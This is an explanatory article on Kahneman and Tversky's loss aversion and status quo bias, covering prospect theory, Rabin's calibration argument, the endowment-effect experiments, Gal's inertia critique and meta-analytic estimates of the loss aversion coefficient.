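# Loss aversion and status quo bias: Kahneman and Tversky's claim, the evidence and its use in reasoning about AI

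## What is loss aversion, and how does it depart from expected utility theory?

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone who would mind losing $100 more than they would enjoy winning $100 will turn down a coin toss at those stakes, even though they would break even on average. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), made this asymmetry part of a general account of how people choose between gambles. Other researchers have since used loss aversion to explain why owners ask more for a thing than they would have paid to get it (the endowment effect), and why people choose an option more often when it is the current or default one (status quo bias). According to Barberis (2012), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, many still regard prospect theory as the best description of how people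 judge risk in experiments. Kahneman won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics largely for prospect theory, six years after Tversky's death.

Economists used expected utility theory both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of what people do. Kahneman and Tversky argued against it as a description.

### The three tenets of expected utility theory

A prospect is a gamble, written as a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The list leaves out outcomes of zero, so (1,000, .50) means a 50% chance of winning 1,000 and a 50% chance of winning nothing. Most people would rather have $800 for sure than an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained this caution by proposing that people judge money by its subjective value, or utility, and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

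Kahneman and Tversky sum up the modern theory, as economists applied it, in three tenets. Expectation is the weighting rule. The utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

U(x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Under asset integration, the chooser adds every gain or loss to existing wealth, w, and accepts the prospect only if U(w + x₁, p₁; …; w + xₙ, pₙ) > u(w). Only the final level of wealth matters, not how the chooser reached it. The remaining tenet, risk aversion, means that u is concave. It flattens as wealth rises, so the chooser prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same average. Risk aversion in this sense differs from loss aversion because it involves no distinction between gains and losses.

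Two of their questions, Problems 11 and 12, test asset integration directly. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. In Problem 11, 70 people imagined that they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, and chose between a 50% chance of 1,000 more and a sure 500. In Problem 12, 68 other people imagined that they had received 2,000, and chose between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. The final wealth is the same in both problems, because the sure option leaves a person 1,500 richer and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal chances. Yet 84% took the sure option in Problem 11, and 69% took the gamble in Problem 12.

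No utility function u can produce that reversal, because the two choices are identical once the bonus is added in, and someone who considers the total money should answer both the same way. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people had ignored the bonus and judged outcomes from a reference point, the level above which an outcome is a gain and below which it is a loss. The choices were hypothetical, which they defended by assuming that people often know how they would behave and had no reason to hide it.

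However, Problems 11 and 12 do not show loss aversion. Neither includes a mixed gamble, one that can end in either a gain or a loss, so nobody had to weigh a loss against a gain. Kahneman and Tversky needed a further premise for loss aversion.

### The value function

Prospect theory replaces u with a value function, v, which gives the subjective value of each gain or loss. It has three properties:

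- its zero is the reference point, and it measures departures from there;
- it is generally concave for gains and commonly convex for losses, so that the step from 100 to 200 matters more than the step from 1,100 to 1,200 in either direction;
- it is steeper for losses than for gains.

The steeper slope is loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky derive it from two observations about even bets to win or lose the same sum: most people find them "distinctly unattractive", and the dislike generally grows with the stake. Take two stakes x > y ≥ 0. If people prefer the smaller bet, then in the theory's notation

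π(.50)v(y) + π(.50)v(−y) > π(.50)v(x) + π(.50)v(−x)

where π(.50) is a decision weight, the number by which the theory replaces a probability of one half. The same weight multiplies every term and cancels, leaving v(y) + v(−y) > v(x) + v(−x). Now set y = 0. Since v(0) = 0, the result is −v(−x) > v(x): losing x hurts more than winning x pleases. Rearranging the inequality instead gives v(−y) − v(−x) > v(x) − v(y), and letting y approach x turns this into a statement about slopes, v′(−x) > v′(x). (A limit strictly yields only "at least as steep", but the slopes cannot be equal over any whole interval.)

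The derivation is sound, but the 1979 evidence for its premise is thin. None of the paper's numbered problems is a mixed gamble. Kahneman and Tversky instead appeal to common experience and to earlier work, including an experiment in which people were indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. If outcomes are weighted by their probabilities, that indifference implies that a loss counts about 1.9 times as much as an equal gain. Five years later, *Choices, Values, and Frames* reported that most of a sample of undergraduates would not stake $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30.

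Numbers for the whole curve came from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. This version of the theory covers prospects with any number of outcomes and allows different decision weights for gains and losses. Its value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent of 0.88 bends each arm of the curve slightly. The multiplier 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, λ, which would be 1 for someone who weighed losses and gains equally. Both numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and later researchers have disputed the size of λ.

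For example, in a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning some larger sum, the loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129. If the two outcomes carry equal decision weights, the gain must have a value of 129 to balance the loss, so x^0.88 = 129 and the gain x is about $251. The ratio of gain to loss exceeds 2.25 because the curve flattens as gains grow. When Tversky and Kahneman asked the students this question, the median answer was $202. The formula summarizes many choices and is only a rough guide to any one of them. For a $25 loss, the median answer was $61, close to the formula's $63, but for a $150 loss it was $280, where the formula gives $377.

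The same experiment shows more neatly that the asymmetry between losses and gains depends on the reference point. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with a gamble whose possible loss was $50, and needed a top prize of $112 to find the two equally attractive. They therefore needed $62 more in possible gain to make up for $30 more in possible loss. When the experimenters added $70 to the three given amounts, so that every outcome was a gain, students needed only $29 more in the top prize to make up for a $30 cut in the lower one.

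The theory's weak point is that whoever applies it has to choose the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky usually took it to be current wealth, but allowed that it could be what a person expected, or their position before a recent loss they have not yet adapted to. If the reference point is expected pay, an unexpected deduction counts as a loss even in a month when the person ends up richer. Barberis notes that Kahneman and Tversky gave little guidance on how to choose the reference point, and gives this as the main reason economists were slow to apply the theory. An investor might measure gains relative to zero, the return on a safe asset or the return they expected, and each choice yields a different prediction.

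### Rabin's calibration argument

A defender of expected utility could reply that refusing even bets is ordinary risk aversion, which concave utility already explains. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, showed what this explanation would cost. Suppose that a person refuses an even chance to lose $100 or win $110, and would refuse it at every level of wealth. The refusal looks harmless, and many people would share it. If concave utility of wealth is the reason, then for every w

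u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Cox and Sadiraj work through this argument in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*. Because u is concave, marginal utility (the slope of u) falls as wealth rises. Winning $110 therefore adds at least 110 times the marginal utility at w + 110, while losing $100 removes at most 100 times the marginal utility at w − 100. Since the person refuses the bet, the utility gained can't exceed the utility lost. Marginal utility at w + 110 is therefore at most 10/11 of marginal utility at w − 100, a point $210 lower. The refusal holds at every wealth level, so marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its previous value with every further $210. After a hundred such steps, when the person is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar adds less than a ten-thousandth of the utility it adds now.

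The utility a person can get from gains is therefore limited. Measured in units of present marginal utility, the first $210 gained adds at most 210, the next $210 adds at most 10/11 of that, and so on, so no gain can add more than 210 × 11, or 2,310. The first $210 lost takes away at least 210, and each further $210 takes away at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. After eight such losses, a total of $1,680, the person has lost more than 2,310 in utility. A person who refuses the small bet must therefore refuse any 50-50 bet with a loss of $1,680, however large the prize.

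Rabin's own bound is tighter, at $1,000, and comes from comparing utility over whole ranges of money instead of slopes at points $210 apart. Call the utility of the last $100 of present wealth r. Because the person refuses the bet, the next $110 adds at most r, the $110 after that at most 10/11 of r, and so on, so no prize can add more than 11r. Losing the first $200 lowers utility by at least 2r, losing the next $200 by at least 2.2r, and the next by at least 2.42r. Five such losses total $1,000 and lower utility by at least 12.2r. This is more than any prize can add, so the person must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion.

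Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, so the curvature of utility over wealth cannot explain why people refuse the small one. Loss aversion offers a simple explanation, because a value curve that bends sharply at the reference point produces caution at small stakes without producing extreme caution at large ones. Under the 1992 formula, with equal weights on the gain and the loss, a person turns down a bet to win $110 or lose $100, but accepts a bet that risks $1,000 if the possible gain is above about $2,513.

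Cox and Sadiraj make the main reply, which is that the axioms of expected utility do not specify what the prizes are. Rabin's conclusion follows if the prizes are levels of final wealth, but not if they are amounts of income, because wealth then no longer appears in the inequality and a refusal at one wealth level does not imply a refusal at the next. In their example, utility is 0.1 + 0.9y for any income y below 1, including losses, and y^0.9 for higher incomes. A person with this utility refuses to risk $100 for $110, and would need a possible gain of about $149 to accept, yet will risk $1,680 for $3,412.

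This is correct as a point about the axioms, but anyone who makes it is accepting what Kahneman and Tversky had claimed. Defining utility over income means dropping asset integration. In the example, a loss of $100 lowers utility by 90 and a gain of $100 raises it by 63, so the function meets the 1979 condition for loss aversion. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) argue likewise in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* that "utility of income" is another term for dependence on a reference point.

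Bleichrodt and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, probability weighting. People who give a one-half chance of winning a weight below 10/21, or about 0.476, will refuse to risk €10 to win €11 even if they value every euro equally, and earlier studies had typically found weights that low. To separate the two explanations, the researchers distinguished two ways of making the chooser richer. The extra money can move the reference point, leaving a bet to lose €10 or win €11, or it can increase the outcomes so that both are gains. Theories of final wealth treat these as the same, and underweighting the chance of winning would produce refusals in both. The researchers conclude that reference dependence explains the refusals, and that probability weighting and curved utility play no part.

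Another defence of expected utility concerns the range of wealth over which people would refuse a small gamble. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, calculated the least risk aversion that refusal over a given range implies, compared it with empirical estimates, and found that refusing small gambles is consistent with expected utility. Rabin's argument needs the refusal to persist over a range of wealth, but the range can be modest. Suppose the person would refuse the small gamble only at wealth levels from $1,680 below the present one to $21,000 above it. In units of present marginal utility, the first $21,000 of a million-dollar prize then adds at most 2,310 and the rest at most about 71, while losing $1,680 lowers utility by at least 2,401, so the person must still refuse the larger gamble.

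Loss aversion does not solve every calibration problem. Cox and Sadiraj construct a different pattern of small-stakes refusals, among gambles that offer only gains, that would create a problem for any theory with a concave curve for gains, including prospect theory. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, extend arguments like Rabin's to general alternatives to expected utility. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, consider the other risks people already face, such as an uncertain income. When those risks are of plausible size, no theory can have people avoid small gambles, prefer prospects that offer a better chance of reaching any given amount, and take the background risks into account. Prospect theory avoids this result only if people judge a small gamble in isolation from the rest of their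 finances, which is a stronger assumption than a steep curve for losses.

### Which tenet loss aversion gives up

Prospect theory departs from all three tenets, but loss aversion conflicts only with asset integration, because the bend in the curve lies at the reference point and moves whenever that point does. Loss aversion is compatible with expectation, since Harry Markowitz had already defined utility on gains and losses in 1952 while still weighting by probability. It is also compatible with risk aversion, because a function that counts each dollar gained as 1 and each dollar lost as 2 is concave throughout. Prospect theory departs from risk aversion because its curve is convex for losses, and from expectation because it uses decision weights.

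Decision weights account for the best-known violation of expected utility, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the version that Kahneman and Tversky used, 82% of 72 people preferred a sure 2,400 to a 33% chance of 2,500 with a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% of them preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Under expected utility, with u(0) = 0, the first preference means that .34u(2,400) > .33u(2,500), and the second means the reverse. Loss aversion does not apply, because every outcome is a gain or zero. Prospect theory can fit both choices if π(.66) + π(.34) < 1, that is, if the weights of two complementary probabilities add up to less than the weight of certainty.

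In prospect theory, people buy insurance because they give a small probability more weight than its size warrants. Of 72 people, 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Loss aversion doesn't explain this preference. Both options are losses, so λ multiplies both sides and cancels, and the convex curve for losses would by itself favour the gamble.

### A description of choice, not a defence of it

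Kahneman and Tversky offered the theory as a descriptive one, about how people do choose, rather than a normative one, about how a rational person should choose. In 1979 they wrote that the theory's departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", among them inconsistent preferences and the choice of options that are worse in every respect. They thought that people normally correct such choices once they notice them, but often have no opportunity to notice.

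Kahneman and Tversky showed this in *Choices, Values, and Frames* by asking 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which give the same odds of winning $250 or losing $750, and so are $10 better either way. When 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. People choose the worse pair because their attitudes to risk are opposite on the two sides of the reference point, and because they tend to take decisions one at a time. The slope of the curve for losses plays no role here, since neither decision sets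 a gain against a loss.

Loss aversion plays a more direct role when a change of wording turns a cost into a loss. In a study from the same article, 132 undergraduates decided whether to accept a gamble with a 10% chance to win $95 and a 90% chance to lose $5, and also whether to pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance to win $100. The two offers have the same monetary outcomes, but 55 students accepted one and refused the other, and 42 of those 55 refused the gamble and bought the ticket. If people's preferences change with the description of a choice, someone might be able to exploit that.

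Kahneman and Tversky presumed that people are entitled to their own values, and they did not conclude that minding losses more than gains is a mistake. They objected to preferences that change when only the description of a choice changes. The usual remedy is to state every decision in terms of total assets, which they thought was easier to recommend than to do. By 1992 they were calling prospect theory "a descriptive, not a normative, theory". They also rejected the argument that competition would eliminate people who choose this way, since people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment without learning to ignore how a choice is worded.

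## Do the endowment effect and status quo bias show loss aversion?

Kahneman and Tversky introduced loss aversion as a claim about gambles. In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler extended it to ordinary possessions to explain why owners ask more for an object than buyers will pay, a gap he named the endowment effect. Standard economic theory predicts almost no gap for a cheap object such as a coffee mug, because owning one barely changes a person's wealth.

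### The mug experiments

The best-known test is in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They gave a coffee mug, which sold for $6 at the bookstore, to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. Owners marked whether they would sell at each price on a list, the other students marked whether they would buy, and the experimenters worked out the price at which supply met demand. Seating had nothing to do with taste, so about half of the 22 students who liked the mugs most should have started without one, and about 11 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds, any of which could be the one that counted, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, and the median buyer would not pay more than $2.25 to $2.75.

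The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated amount of cash. They made 12, 11 and 10 trades in those markets, compared with the 11 that theory predicted each time. Neither the effort of trading nor confusion about the forms can therefore explain why so few mugs were sold. In a later version, the experimenters drew the price at random so that nobody could gain by misstating a value. There were still only 6 trades, compared with the 14.5 they expected.

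The gap in such markets could come from owners' reluctance to sell or buyers' reluctance to buy. To find out which, the researchers divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into sellers, buyers and choosers. The choosers had no mug, and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers both went home with either a mug or cash, and differed only in whether they started with a mug. Yet the choosers valued the mug about as much as buyers did, so most of the gap came from owners' reluctance to part with it.

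Loss aversion roughly predicts these numbers. Suppose a mug is worth m dollars to someone acquiring it, losses count λ times as much as gains, and the value curve is nearly straight over such small sums. A chooser then prefers the mug to any sum below m, while a seller, for whom giving up the mug is a loss, will not accept less than λm. Dividing the sellers' median by the choosers' gives a λ of about 2.3. A repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, with medians of $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers, gives 2.0.

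The buyers' offers fit the theory less well. If buyers counted the money they paid as a loss, they would offer only m/λ, or about $1.37 in the first study and $1.75 in the second. Buyers in the first study offered more than twice that. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, argue that people do not treat money spent on normal purchases as a loss. They may well be right, but the theory's prediction then depends on a judgement about what buyers count as a loss.

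### Why indifference curves cross

An indifference curve joins combinations of two goods that a person likes equally. According to textbooks, two such curves can never cross, but loss aversion implies that they can.

Someone might pay 50 cents for an extra pen but want a dollar to give one up. If they start with five pens and no money, they are just as happy with four pens and $1, three pens and $2, and so on down to one pen and $4. If they start with $4.50 and no pens, they are just as happy with one pen and $4, two pens and $3.50, and so on up to five pens and $2. These two indifference curves cross at one pen and $4. If preferences did not depend on the starting point, this person would have to like five pens as much as five pens plus $2, since both would be as good as one pen and $4.

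Jack Knetsch gave one group five pens and another $4.50, then made both a series of offers. He used their answers to draw each group's average indifference curve, which joins the combinations of pens and money that people value equally. The two curves crossed, and the pens were worth more money to those who had started with them. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (1991), Tversky and Kahneman built a general theory in which people judge each attribute of an option as a gain or loss from a reference point. The crossing shows only that the starting point matters, because anything that makes owners ask more than buyers offer would produce it.

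### Preference for the current option

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), using questionnaires that 486 students answered. In one question, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. The neutral version describes the inheritance only as a large sum of money. In the other versions, a significant part of it is already in one of the four investments, and the student learns that the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

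Across all their questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option chosen by 25% of people in a neutral four-way choice would be chosen by 38.5% if it were presented as the status quo. If the other three options shared the rest equally, each would get 20.5%, so the status quo option would be nearly twice as popular as an equally attractive rival. They saw a similar pattern in real decisions. Longer-serving Harvard employees were less likely than newer ones to pick recently introduced health plans, and few members of a large pension scheme for college staff changed how they split their contributions between funds.

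The questionnaire results have mostly held up. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 American participants. They found strong support for the bias in the scenarios about a budget, an investment portfolio and college jobs, but not in the one about the colour of a car.

Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey of Californian electricity customers that found a much larger effect. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% ranked their current arrangement first out of six, and only 5.7% preferred the less reliable service at a 30% discount. Among customers who already had the less reliable service, 58.3% ranked it first, and only 5.8% would have paid 30% more for the better one. Some customers with the less reliable service may have grown used to power cuts, but habit can't explain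 the results for mugs received minutes earlier or for imaginary inheritances.

### From the effects to loss aversion

The argument that loss aversion lies behind these effects runs as follows:

- an owner's reference point includes the object, so giving it up is a loss, while for anyone else getting it is a gain;
- a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size;
- owners therefore ask more than others offer, and people who already have an option tend to keep it;
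- people do behave in this way, and nothing else in the experiments would make them do so.

Loss aversion is enough to produce both effects if people judge gains and losses relative to what they already have. Inferring loss aversion from the effects is harder because it requires ruling out every other cause. In the standard experiments, people always have to act to give something up but not to keep it, so a reluctance to lose looks the same as a reluctance to act. Samuelson and Zeckhauser regarded loss aversion as only part of the explanation.

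Switching costs are the simplest alternative explanation to loss aversion. The inheritance question excludes fees, and the token markets show that filling in a form did not deter anyone from trading. But a token has a stated cash value, while a mug's owner has to work out what the mug is worth, and that effort may be enough reason to keep it. People who are unsure of their preferences also have a sensible reason to keep what they have. Someone who cannot tell which investment is better might take the great-uncle's choice as a hint.

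Regret could also explain status quo bias, since people may expect to blame themselves more for a bad result if it follows from something they did. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in 1992 that people tended to do nothing even when doing nothing would lead to a change. Loss aversion can fit this finding if the reference point is the result of doing nothing, but the bias is then towards inaction rather than the status quo.

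The economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reproduced the usual gap for mugs, then made it disappear by training the participants, giving them paid practice and keeping their answers anonymous. They concluded that the gaps reflect "subjects' misconceptions about the nature of the experimental task". If that is right, the token markets are a weaker control than they seem, because students may understand how to price a token and still misunderstand what they are being asked about a mug. However, the buyers in the version without a gap had also held the mugs, which might have made them feel like owners.

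### Gal's inertia account

The most developed alternative comes from David Gal, who began to doubt loss aversion as a graduate student. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Gal ran a mug experiment in 2003 and found the usual gap, but noticed that most participants didn't care much about the mugs.

Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, starts from the principle that people leave things as they are unless they have a motive to change them, such as the prospect of being better off. The prospect of being equally well off is not a motive. If preferences were precise, this would rarely matter, because an extra penny would break any tie. Gal therefore adds that preferences are vague. Someone might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to about $7. This person will not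 pay more than $3 for a mug, because buying is a clear improvement only below that price. Someone with the same preferences who already owns the mug will not sell it for less than $7, so the buying and selling prices differ even though neither person gives losses extra weight.

To show that inertia can occur without a loss, Gal asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia, and offered to swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% kept their coin. Kahneman had said that loss aversion should not apply to swaps of equivalent money, so something else must explain the refusals. But the experiment does not show that inertia is strong enough to explain the mug results. Gal also cites work by Gretchen Chapman in which most people would trade an item for an identical one if they received a nickel, while the mug owners at Simon Fraser wanted over $4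 more than buyers would pay.

Gal answers that the range of indifference is narrow for identical things and wide for a mug and money. This is plausible, but the account then needs a measure of the range that is independent of the price gap. In 1994, Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes had tried to measure it by asking people which sums they definitely would and definitely would not pay or accept. Each person's range of buying prices tended to lie wholly below their range of selling prices, so vagueness did not seem to explain the gap. Gal replied that the gap between buying and selling prices is itself the range of indifference. This reply is circular. Gal had accused loss aversion's defenders of the same fault, because they cited the endowment effect as evidence of loss aversion and loss aversion as the cause of the endowment effect.

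The choosers are also hard to explain by inertia, as Gal does. They have no mug to keep and must pick something at every price, so inertia should not pull them either way. If they resolved their indecision evenly, their values would fall about halfway between those of buyers and sellers, around $5.00 in the first study and $4.50 in the second. The actual medians were $3.12 and $3.50. These figures are compatible with Gal's account, but loss aversion explains why the choosers are closer to the buyers.

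Inertia also fails to explain the answers to a question in Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 article, because people couldn't choose to keep their present position. They imagined that a training job was ending and chose between job A, with limited social contact and a 20-minute commute, and job D, which was moderately sociable but had a 60-minute commute. Job A was chosen by 70% of people when the training job had been isolated with a 10-minute commute, and by 33% when it had been very sociable with an 80-minute commute. Loss aversion accounts for the difference, because it makes people give more weight to whichever attribute is about to get worse. A preference for the familiar would also account for it, since the more popular job in each version was the one closer to the training job.

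Gal also uses inertia to explain choices about gambles, arguing that turning down a bet is a way of doing nothing. Of 133 undergraduates, fewer than 2% would accept an even bet to win or lose $100. Yet when the same students divided an imaginary $100 between a sure 3% return and an even chance of doubling or losing the money, 78% put at least some of it into the gamble, and 23% put in all of it. Some may have split the money only because they were asked to divide it, but that cannot explain the 23% who gambled everything.

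### Paying to keep

Gal and the marketing researcher Derek Rucker later designed experiments in which keeping an item requires an action, just as getting one does. They call this the retention paradigm in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2017). Some participants stated the most they would pay to obtain an item, and others the most they would pay to retain one they owned. One comparison was between what people would pay to keep a fibre-optic internet connection and what they would pay to get one. Another was between how long people would drive to recover a notebook they had left behind and how long they would drive to fetch a new one.

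Loss aversion predicts that people will pay λ times as much to keep an item as to get it, where λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. With a λ of 2, someone who would pay $3 for a new mug should pay $6 to keep an old one. People give up money in both cases, so any extra weight on the payment is the same, but the item is a gain in one case and a loss in the other. Gal and Rucker found little difference between the two prices in most cases, and for everyday goods the price to get the item was more often the higher one.

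They also ran a version without prices. Participants received a pen or a chocolate bar, then had to choose between keeping it and exchanging it for the other. About the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with. When the researchers instead asked people whether they would like to exchange, the usual endowment effect appeared. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, finds this version more convincing than the pricing questions, which were hypothetical and so exposed no one to a real loss.

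Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2020), in *The Endowment Effect*, ran the pricing test with real objects. Participants found a college-branded pen at their desks. Sellers and keepers were told that the pen was theirs and used it for a dull task. Sellers then named a price for it, and keepers said how much they would pay not to lose it. On average, keepers offered about as much as buyers did, and much less than sellers demanded. Smitizsky and colleagues conclude that sellers and buyers price things strategically, asking high and offering low as they would in a real market. This would also explain why choosers in the mug experiments set lower prices than sellers, since choosers were not bargaining with anyone.

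Defenders of loss aversion can still dispute the reference point. *Meta loss aversion* (2018), a post on an economics blog, suggests that people who must pay to keep an item already think of themselves as not having it, so keeping it feels like a gain. Gal and Rucker's participants mostly reported seeing the choices as the losses or gains the researchers intended, which counts against this. The objection would also be stronger if the reference point could be identified independently of the result. Expectations might determine it, because people told they will lose a pen unless they pay for it no longer expect to keep it. Heffetz and List tested this with a mug and a pen, varying only how likely participants were to own each, and found no evidence that expectations alone reproduce any of the endowment effect. Kahneman told Undark that every experiment that failed to find loss aversion had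 an explanation, and that it was hard to imagine falsifying the principle, but that it remained useful.

### The replies of 2018

The *Journal of Consumer Psychology* published Gal and Rucker's article in 2018 with two replies, both of which conceded a good deal. Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz agreed that loss aversion is less robust than most researchers had assumed, and that the endowment effect and status quo bias have several possible explanations. They thought the retention experiments were too artificial to be strong evidence, because people rarely have to make an active choice to keep what they already own. They thought the best evidence for loss aversion was that people refuse bets that favour them. They argued that researchers should ask when loss aversion occurs and how strong it is.

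Higgins and Liberman (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points*, kept the idea of a reference point but dropped the claim that losses generally matter more than gains. They argued that people are more sensitive to changes near a reference point, and that this can apply to gains as much as to losses. Just catching a train is more pleasing than catching it with time to spare, and just missing it is more painful than arriving far too late. The status quo also need not be neutral. For someone intent on progress, staying in the same place is a loss compared with the goal, so a strong dislike of losses could push that person towards change.

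Gal and Rucker answered in *Loss Aversion, Intellectual Inertia, and a Call for a More Contrarian Science* (2018). By then neither set of critics was arguing that the endowment effect alone proved general loss aversion. The remaining disagreement was over whether loss aversion contributes to the effect at all.

Researchers can test whether loss aversion causes the endowment effect, without arguing over reference points, by measuring both in the same people. If it does, those who weigh losses most heavily in gambles should also show the widest gap between selling and buying prices. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023), Chapman, Dean and colleagues measured both in surveys of 4,000 American adults, who priced lottery tickets with real money at stake. They found the usual gap, but it had little relation to loss aversion. Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann had found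 a strong positive correlation in 2007 among customers of a car manufacturer, in an experiment that used a model car as the good. The difference in goods may explain the different results. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expected loss aversion to affect things people own to use, but expected no endowment effect for things valued only for the cash they will bring, and a lottery ticket is closer to the second kind.

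## How large is loss aversion, and does it hold for small stakes?

Simonson and Kivetz thought people's refusal of favourable bets was the best evidence for loss aversion. Bets also let researchers measure it, using the loss aversion coefficient λ. Published averages range from 1.07, which is hardly any loss aversion, to almost 2. Much of the disagreement comes from which bets the researchers counted and how participants saw them.

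### Why only mixed gambles can measure λ

Since λ cancels out of a choice between losses and never appears in a choice between gains, only a mixed gamble can reveal it. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, show how λ follows from a point of indifference. Suppose someone is indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a chance p of winning x and a chance 1 − p of losing y. If u is the value of an amount before any extra weight on losses, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses, then

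w⁺(p)u(x) = λw⁻(1 − p)u(y), so λ = [w⁺(p) / w⁻(1 − p)] × [u(x) / u(y)]

The same choice can therefore give different values of λ. If a person is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, λ is 1.5 when value is proportional to money and the two weights are equal. With equal weights and the 1992 exponent of 0.88, it is 1.43. If value is proportional to money but the chance of winning has a weight of 0.5 and the chance of losing a weight of 0.4, it is about 1.88.

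Some researchers also let the curve bend differently for gains and losses, which makes λ depend on the unit of money. With exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2 in dollars becomes 1.26 in cents, even though the person's choices are the same.

The need for mixed gambles also limits what replications of the 1979 paper can show. A 2020 study by Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the paper's problems in multiple countries and found most of the original patterns. This is good evidence for other parts of prospect theory, but none of the problems is a mixed gamble, so someone with a λ of 1 and someone with a λ of 3 could answer all of them the same way.

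### The first estimates

The 1992 figure of 2.25 comes from 25 students who chose between imaginary gambles. Brown and colleagues point out that the 1992 article gives neither a mean nor any measure of how much the students varied. Finance researchers have nevertheless used 2.25 in their simulations for decades. In 2020, Barberis and two co-authors warned that the 1992 estimates were old and came from few people, and that their own results depended heavily on such numbers.

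In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky relied on older research instead of testing mixed gambles themselves, and that research is also open to dispute. Eldad Yechiam, a behavioural scientist at the Technion in Israel, reviewed it in *Acceptable losses* (2018) and concluded that supporters of loss aversion had over-interpreted it. According to Yechiam, the early studies showed that people give extra weight to very large losses but often not to smaller ones, and later writers cited some of these studies as evidence of loss aversion even though the studies had not found it. Brown and colleagues, however, describe one of these sources, a 1979 paper by Fishburn and Kochenberger, as documenting loss aversion. Both readings could be right if the losses in that paper were mostly large.

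### What the meta-analyses included

In the published version of their paper, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. They accepted any empirical paper that estimated λ, including those using data from stock prices, television game shows and transport surveys. They left out studies that only compared buying and selling prices, because most were not meant to measure λ, and calculating it from their data would have required new assumptions.

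Almost 94% of the estimates in the 2021 version were above 1. However, the median was only 1.69, below the mean, which a minority of very high estimates had raised. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) explain in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that averages of λ also have a built-in upward bias. For example, a person who gives losses twice the weight of gains has a λ of 2, and a person who gives gains twice the weight of losses has a λ of 0.5. These preferences are equal and opposite, but the average λ is 1.25.

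Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, who circulated their meta-analysis in 2018 and published it in 2024, were much stricter about which studies they included. They used only published experiments on mixed gambles for which they could obtain the raw data, and fitted the same version of prospect theory to each dataset. This left 19 estimates from 17 articles, with a mean λ of 1.31. Only six of the 19 showed significant loss aversion. Using one formula removes differences due to each researcher's assumptions, but the sample is small and the results varied widely between studies.

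An earlier meta-analysis, by Neumann and Böckenholt in 2014, covered 109 estimates from 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands. It gave a λ of 1.49, or 1.73 in a model that accounted for differences between studies. Unpublished studies found less loss aversion than published ones, which suggests the published record may overstate the effect.

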